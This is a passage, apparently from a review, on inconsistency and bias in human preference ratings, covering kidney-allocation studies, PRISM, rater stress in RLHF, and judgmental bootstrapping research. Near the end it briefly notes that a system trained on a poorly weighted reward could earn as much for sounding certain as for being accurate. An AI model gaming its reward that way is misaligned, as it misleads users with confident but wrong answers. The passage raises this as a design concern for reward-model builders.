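Even a perfectly consistent person would get somewhat different models from different sessions, because 60 choices are not enough to determine her policy exactly. Boerstler and colleagues therefore simulated a judge who always followed a fixed list of rules. In the second experiment, the simulated judge's models agreed on 88.6 per cent of all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same real person agreed on 79.6 per cent, and models of different people on 73.4 per cent. So a little over half of the disagreement between models of the same person, 11.4 of 20.4 percentage points, could come from having so few choices.

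They attribute the remaining nine points to people changing how they decide. But the simulated judge never made random errors, so a real person who always decided the same way but made some random errors would also have scored below 88.6 per cent. A fairer comparison would give the simulated judge as much random error as people showed on the repeated pairs.

Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of change, because they found that models from sessions further apart in time agreed less. Constant random error would not cause this, since it affects sessions a day apart as much as sessions a week apart. But the correlation between time apart and agreement was only −0.12, so most of the disagreement between sessions had little to do with the time between them.

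They then divided participants by how consistent their repeated answers were and how similar their session models were. The most stable group, 147 people above the median on both measures, came to rely more on whichever feature mattered most to them. The choices alone do not show whether this shift came from fatigue, which a developer would want to ignore, or from a policy that became clearer with practice, which a developer would want to follow.

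The least stable group, 153 people who were below the median on both measures, was much harder to predict. Neural networks fitted to each person's choices had error rates 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. For a single model fitted to everybody's choices, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors than the individual networks in every group. Some gap is unavoidable because people who contradict themselves have a lower noise ceiling, so the gap does not show that the networks learned these people's policies badly.

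A further test gives some evidence that the policies changed. The researchers trained networks on one session and tested them on later ones. For the least stable group, errors rose with the number of choices since training for three of the four training sessions. Constant noise would not produce that rise, but growing fatigue could.

The study's appendix compares these learned policies with what people said about them. Participants who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them and also ranked the features. The two groups with more consistent answers had the larger gaps between reported scores and learned importance, even though their weights are easier to estimate. People in these groups seemed to use only a few features while reporting that many mattered.

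This result was only borderline significant, and the groups did not differ reliably when the researchers used the rankings instead. The measure may also favour people who use many features, because two evenly spread sets of weights are always fairly similar. Still, the result does not support the idea that people's descriptions fail to match their policies mainly because they judge inconsistently.

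### When many raters shift together

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe how stressful working conditions might shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. Suppose a rater normally picks response A over B with probability p₀, and stress changes this by δ. If raters give a fraction f of the labels under stress, the overall chance of picking A is:

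p = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ is 0.5, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, the chance of picking A rises from 50 to 53 per cent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this three-percentage-point increase.

Raters who share a vendor, a schedule and a type of material may also give correlated labels. This does not change the size of the shift, but it makes the dataset less informative than it looks:

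effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1, they supply about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Training can then enlarge the shift. A change from 50 to 53 per cent adds 0.12 to the difference between the two rewards in a Bradley-Terry model. Developers training an AI system on the reward usually penalise it for moving too far from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, the extra reward multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

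This mathematics shows what would happen if such a shift existed, but the values of f, δ and ρ are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters under strain favour responses that comfort the user immediately and postpone practical advice. They make five predictions, including that this preference grows as raters see more distressing material, and they outline a pilot study but report no results. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Testing the prediction about exposure would require records that AI companies and their vendors keep private.

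### Answers without opinions

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that people often answer without holding an opinion. They base this partly on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. They distinguish answers given without an opinion, or "non-attitudes", from preferences people construct on the spot, mistakes in doing the task, and genuine preferences.

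Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points differently. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These cases show that large contradictions occur, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected them for being large. The labels are also interpretations. The definition of a non-attitude includes having content that gives no plausible basis for a preference, which helps explain why all the contradictions about greetings and similar small talk received that label. But a rater could have an opinion about a greeting and use the scale carelessly.

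They also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs she rated. This figure probably overstates rater inconsistency. PRISM participants saw up to four different answers to each opening prompt, and a rater who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 has not contradicted herself. The appendix reports about 44,000 similar pairs, which is roughly the number that pairing different answers to the same opening prompt would produce.

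A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings by 100 people of how harmful various prompts are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they judged to mean the same thing. In two of these pairs, more than a fifth of raters gave the two prompts scores over 30 points apart. In one pair, two versions of a question about finding flaws in software averaged 48 and 49, so individual differences mostly cancelled out. In the other, two versions of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor averaged 80 and 65. Adding more raters would not remove that gap, although some raters may have thought that the first version, which mentioned ignoring alarms, really was worse.

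Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Raters who were more consistent than average scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the others did. But this analysis measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to her ratings in general, rather than by using repeated prompts. A careful rater who sees some privacy prompts as harmless and others as dangerous could therefore count as inconsistent.

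The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts, their most striking figure. But in the appendix, 17 verdicts change when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 change when only the less consistent ones do. The 18.6 per cent may combine both counts, in which case filtering out inconsistent raters changes about 11 per cent of verdicts. Each verdict also came from samples of just five raters, which makes close votes easy to reverse. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

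### What developers can do about it

Repeating some items is the cheapest way to measure rater inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, so that raters are less likely to remember their first answers. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. The repeats also help to estimate the weights.

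They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. If a rater's picks disagree on 18 per cent of repeats, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify a rater who guesses, but not to rank ordinary raters by reliability. Five hundred repeats across all raters would reduce the standard error for the group to less than 2 points. No number of repeats will detect a stable bias, or a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

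Halving the random error takes four times as many judgements per rater. PRISM participants gave far too few for individual estimates, as the correlation of 0.021 between halves of their histories shows. Asking only easy questions would not solve the problem because, for the same difference in cues, a pick that the rater makes 99 per cent of the time provides about one twenty-fifth as much information about her weights as one she makes half the time. Long sessions may also tire her and change the policy that the developer is trying to estimate, so spreading the work over several days is safer.

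When more judgements are too expensive, a developer can use a random-slope model to pull each rater's weights towards the group average, though this cannot correct a bias that the whole group shares. Suppose raters' true weights on length have a standard deviation of 3, and the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate for a rater with eight ratings should then be 42 per cent her own and 58 per cent the group's. With 100 ratings, her own share rises to 90 per cent.

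Noise-robust losses change the training instead of the data. A simple version assumes that raters accidentally reverse a fixed share of their picks, ε:

P(rater picks A) = (1 − ε)σ(r_A − r_B) + ε(1 − σ(r_A − r_B))

Allowing for a fixed rate of accidental labels prevents a few careless ones from having too much influence on pairs where one response is clearly better. But in the kidney studies, people rarely changed their answers to easy questions and often changed them on hard ones. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model already predicts that pattern, and a fixed accident rate does not fit it well. The formula also assumes that accidents are equally likely in both directions, so it does not correct for a shift that raters share.

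Keswani and colleagues discuss other methods that give more weight to recent choices. This makes sense if the rater has changed her mind, but if she is getting tired, it gives the most weight to her worst judgements. They tested none of these methods on the kidney data.

A developer could also give less weight to inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose. If those raters are more lenient about harm, this would make the reward model stricter as well as less noisy. The developer would be changing whose views count, even if they only meant to remove noise. Screening raters in advance is unlikely to help, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency.

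The most direct remedy is to show the rater her two conflicting answers and ask what changed. Neither kidney study did this, although Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot explain why people change, and call for richer data about their reasons. People can invent reasons after the fact, so a developer should check an explanation against the rater's later choices. If she says she now finds long answers tiresome, and her later choices agree, the developer can give her earlier choices less weight. If she says she could not decide, recording a tie makes more sense.

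## Can a model of a rater judge better than the rater?

The equation fitted to the rater in the eight-case example always gives the same response the same score, but the rater may not. If a developer uses the equation's scores instead of hers, her random errors disappear, but so does anything she noticed that the cues leave out. The equation's scores are better than hers if the errors hurt her judgments more than the extra knowledge helped them.

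Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, because the improvement comes entirely from the judge's own past judgements. It is unrelated to the statistical resampling method also called bootstrapping. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes it as a type of expert system, which a researcher builds by regressing an expert's forecasts on the information the expert used.

### What the model gains and loses

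A model follows its own weights perfectly, so in the lens model equation its Rₛ is 1 and the term for the leftovers vanishes. Its correlation with the criterion is then just G Rₑ. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, subtracted the judge's own achievement from this to get the model's advantage:

advantage = G Rₑ (1 − Rₛ) − C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the gain from consistency. The second is the loss from throwing away the judge's unmodelled knowledge, and it is zero if C is zero. Rearranging shows that the judge beats her model only if:

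C > [G Rₑ / √(1 − Rₑ²)] × √[(1 − Rₛ) / (1 + Rₛ)]

The rater in the example had a G of 0.72 in a world with an Rₑ of 0.8, so a model of her would reach an achievement of 0.58. She reached 0.57 herself because she was so steady. If her scores also contained random error with a variance of 100, her Rₛ would drop to 0.79 and her achievement to 0.45, while a well-estimated model would stay at 0.58. To beat the model at that Rₛ, she would need a C above 0.33, which means her departures from the equation would have to be informative, perhaps because she noticed missing steps that nobody had coded.

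The model still falls well short of the 0.80 that the right weights would achieve, because it reproduces her preference for length. If a judge's policy is bad enough, applying it consistently doesn't help. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the same features. The doctors had therefore seen the relevant information and combined it badly, and a model of their ratings would have done the same.

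### Clinicians and personality profiles

Goldberg tested the idea on psychiatric diagnosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each consisting of 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Many psychologists thought a weighted sum was unsuitable for this task because they believed the pattern of scores mattered more than the separate scores. Goldberg fitted a simple regression to each clinician's ratings and compared both the clinician's ratings and the model's predictions with the patients' actual diagnoses.

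| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical clinician | 0.31 |
| Model of all 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.33 |
| All 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.35 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | 0.43 |
| Regression fitted to the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model beat the clinician in 25 of 29 cases, though usually by very little. The clinicians had some unmodelled knowledge, with an average C of 0.08, but by the formula above they would have needed about 0.13 to beat their models. In one group of 181 patients, C was high enough, at 0.19. The clinicians' weights matched the world poorly in that group, and they beat their models by 0.20 to 0.13.

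Goldberg fitted each of these models to 861 judgements. When he fitted them to only 86 profiles and tested them on the other 775, 72 per cent still beat their clinicians. In a separate analysis of 200 patients, he used only 33 profiles, or three per cue, and 62 per cent of the models beat their clinicians, with an average gain of 0.01. PRISM participants supplied fewer than two ratings per cue on average, so a model fitted to just one of them would have even less data per cue.

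Averaging the clinicians' judgments helped more than modelling them. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so a model of the average had little left to gain, and it lost some of the group's knowledge. But averaging requires every clinician to judge every case. Once fitted, the model of the average can judge cases without the clinicians, and it still beat the typical clinician. A reward model fitted to pooled labels is roughly comparable to this model of the average.

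Goldberg also looked for a way to identify the best judge without knowing the diagnoses, and found none that worked reliably. How consistently a clinician followed his own policy was unrelated to his accuracy. A developer who keeps only the most consistent raters may therefore not be keeping the most accurate ones.

### How often the gain appears

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore thought people could apply it blindly when they need it most, which is when they have no good criterion.

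Later reviews support the word "slightly" more than the words "almost any". In the working-paper version of their meta-analysis, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of those judges. They calculated the second figure by multiplying G by Rₑ rather than by testing the models on new cases, which they warn is the only way to establish how well a model does.

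Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people rarely get any in real life. Across 35 studies with 52 tasks and 1,110 models, the average gain of model over judge was 0.07 (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.13). They write that the model did better in 42 of the tasks, but their task-by-task results show a gain in 35, no difference in six and a loss in 11, with a median gain of 0.04.

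It is unclear whether models improve more on novices or on experts. In the main analysis, they improved on novices by 0.12 and on experts by 0.03. In a subset of the studies that was corrected for measurement error, the improvement was larger for experts (0.22) than for novices (0.17).

Karelaia and Hogarth found that a model of a judge improved more on the judge when the researcher supplied the cue values, when the cues overlapped less, and when judges were inexpert and had no chance to learn. Raters of AI responses seldom find out whether a judgement was right, which favours the model. But they have to find the cues in the text themselves, and the cues overlap heavily, both of which favour the rater.

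Even the units of a cue can decide the result. In a 1976 study that Dawes describes, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. They were right 74 per cent of the time and their models 72 per cent, which made the study a well-known exception to the rule. Goldberg then noticed that some of the ratios were highly skewed, rescaled them and refitted the models, and 72 per cent of the models now beat their officers. Response length is usually skewed too, so a developer who counts words might get a worse model of a rater than one who counts doublings. (The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right 80 per cent of the time and beat 31 of the 43 officers.)

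### Bail decisions and missing outcomes

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to hundreds of thousands of bail cases in New York City, in which a judge decided whether a defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. One algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court if released. Another predicted the judges' decisions, and it outperformed the judges. On average, then, judges' departures from the predicted decisions did more harm than good. Because the model pooled many judges, some of its advantage may come from averaging out differences between them, not only from removing each judge's inconsistency.

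Comparing a judge with a model is harder here than in Goldberg's study, because some outcomes are missing. The researchers could see every decision, but they could learn whether a defendant would miss court only if the judge released him. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and the judge jails the one who makes threats in the courtroom. The released defendant is probably safer, so anyone who estimates the jailed defendant's risk from what the released one did will underestimate it. A model could then seem to have found a harmless defendant whom the judge jailed for no reason.

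Some judges are more lenient than others, and cases reach them more or less at random. Kleinberg and his colleagues used this to test their algorithm. They began with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of these to jail until its release rate matched that of a stricter judge, and they compared the results. This method can show what happens when the algorithm jails more people than the lenient judges did, but not when it releases people whom every judge jailed.

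Feedback on AI has the same gap whenever a developer wants to use outcomes. If a user picks one of two programs and runs it, the developer learns whether that program works but nothing about the other. If the user can spot broken code at a glance, the rejected programs will be worse than the ones that were run, so a developer who judges them by those results will overestimate them.

### Without an outcome to check against

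Most of what reward models score can't be checked against something like a diagnosis or a court record. A developer can compare the model's scores only with more judgements, from the same rater or from other people.

Suppose the rater could score a response many times without remembering it. Her average score would reflect both the coded cues and her stable preferences about things nobody coded. A single new score would differ from that average by her random error, while the model's prediction would differ from it by the effect of her uncoded preferences, plus any error in the model's weights. If her random errors have a variance of 100 and her uncoded preferences a variance of 40, then, ignoring error in the weights, the model's prediction will typically be about 6 points from her average and a new score about 10 points from it.

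Developers rarely know which of these two variances is larger. In PRISM, the regression with all 12 text features explained only about a quarter of the variation in scores within conversations. If the rest is mostly noise, even that simple model may describe people's settled views better than one of their own scores does. If the rest is mostly preferences that the features missed, the model is a poor substitute for the raters. Having raters score some items more than once would help to show which is the case. A neural reward model, which isn't limited to listed cues, should lose less of what raters know.

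A reward model could also predict the majority view better than a single rater does. The study of literary taste by Chung and colleagues allows a rough check. Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement was 0.14, where 0 is chance. If chance means agreeing half the time, two readers agreed on about 57 per cent of pairs, and a new reader from the same group would match the majority of three on at most 60 per cent. A model trained on majority choices matched the majority on 67.7 per cent. This comparison favours the model, but the new reader's figure is only a calculation, because Chung and colleagues never tested a fourth reader.

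There is less evidence about agreement with experts. Only four of the 52 tasks in Kaufmann and Wittmann's review had a subjective criterion, such as a physician's opinion. In those four, the models' average gain over the judges was 0.03, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.25, so the models could have been noticeably better or worse.

None of this removes a bias that raters share. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, a model of them will weight it wrongly too. The model can also make the bias more harmful. A rater who likes length but makes random errors will sometimes pick a short response anyway. A model with her weights doesn't have those random errors, so a developer who uses it to choose the best of many responses will get long ones more reliably than if she had chosen.

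### Do the exact weights matter?

Goldberg and others explained bootstrapping by saying that the model extracts a judge's valid policy from her erratic behaviour. Dawes pointed out that any formula is perfectly consistent, so if this explanation is right, a model of a judge should also beat formulas whose weights don't come from the judge.

He and Bernard Corrigan made that comparison in 1974. For each of five tasks they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the sign of each weight so that every cue counted in the right direction. They also tried giving all the cues equal weight. The table shows the average correlations with the criterion.

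| What people judged | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Assigned value of an ellipse | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

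The models of judges beat the judges every time, but equal weights always beat those models, and random weights did about as well as the models. The judges evidently knew something about whether each cue should raise or lower a judgment, but these results give little reason to think that the sizes of their weights reflected any further expertise.

The reason is that changing the weights often barely changes the predictions, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". If X and Y are uncorrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the formulas rises to 0.93.

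The same arithmetic applies to predicting a rater's judgments instead of a diagnosis. Suppose a developer ignores the estimated weights in the eight-case example and gives accuracy, length and lack of hedging one point each. This rule's scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the rater's fitted scores. The rule ties six of the 28 pairs of responses and orders 21 of the other 22 as she does. But it counts hedging as heavily as accuracy, while her real weight on accuracy is almost six times as large as her weight on hedging. A developer who looked only at the correlation and the pair orderings might miss this difference and think the rule had captured her policy.

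High accuracy on held-out judgements is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered a rater's weights. There is also a case against estimating weights from very little data, because Dawes says that regression needs as many as 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. For the 12 features in PRISM, that would be 180 to 240 ratings from each participant.

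Equal weights have limits too. Someone has to know the sign of each cue, and in human feedback people often disagree about the sign. For instance, LMArena's voters punish refusals, while the raters in HH-RLHF tend to reward them. The sizes of the weights also matter more when desirable qualities conflict. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, as accuracy and brevity might, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y falls to 0.50.

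Training an AI system on the reward can expose differences that don't show up in a test of predictive accuracy. Under the rater's fitted policy, correcting an inaccurate response adds 20 points and removing its hedges adds 3.5. Under the equal-weight rule, both changes add the same amount, so a system could get as much reward for sounding certain as for being right. To find out which rule describes her, a developer should show her pairs of equally long responses, one accurate but hedged and the other inaccurate but confident. The two responses in each pair tie under the equal-weight rule, but the accurate one scores 16.5 points higher under her fitted policy.
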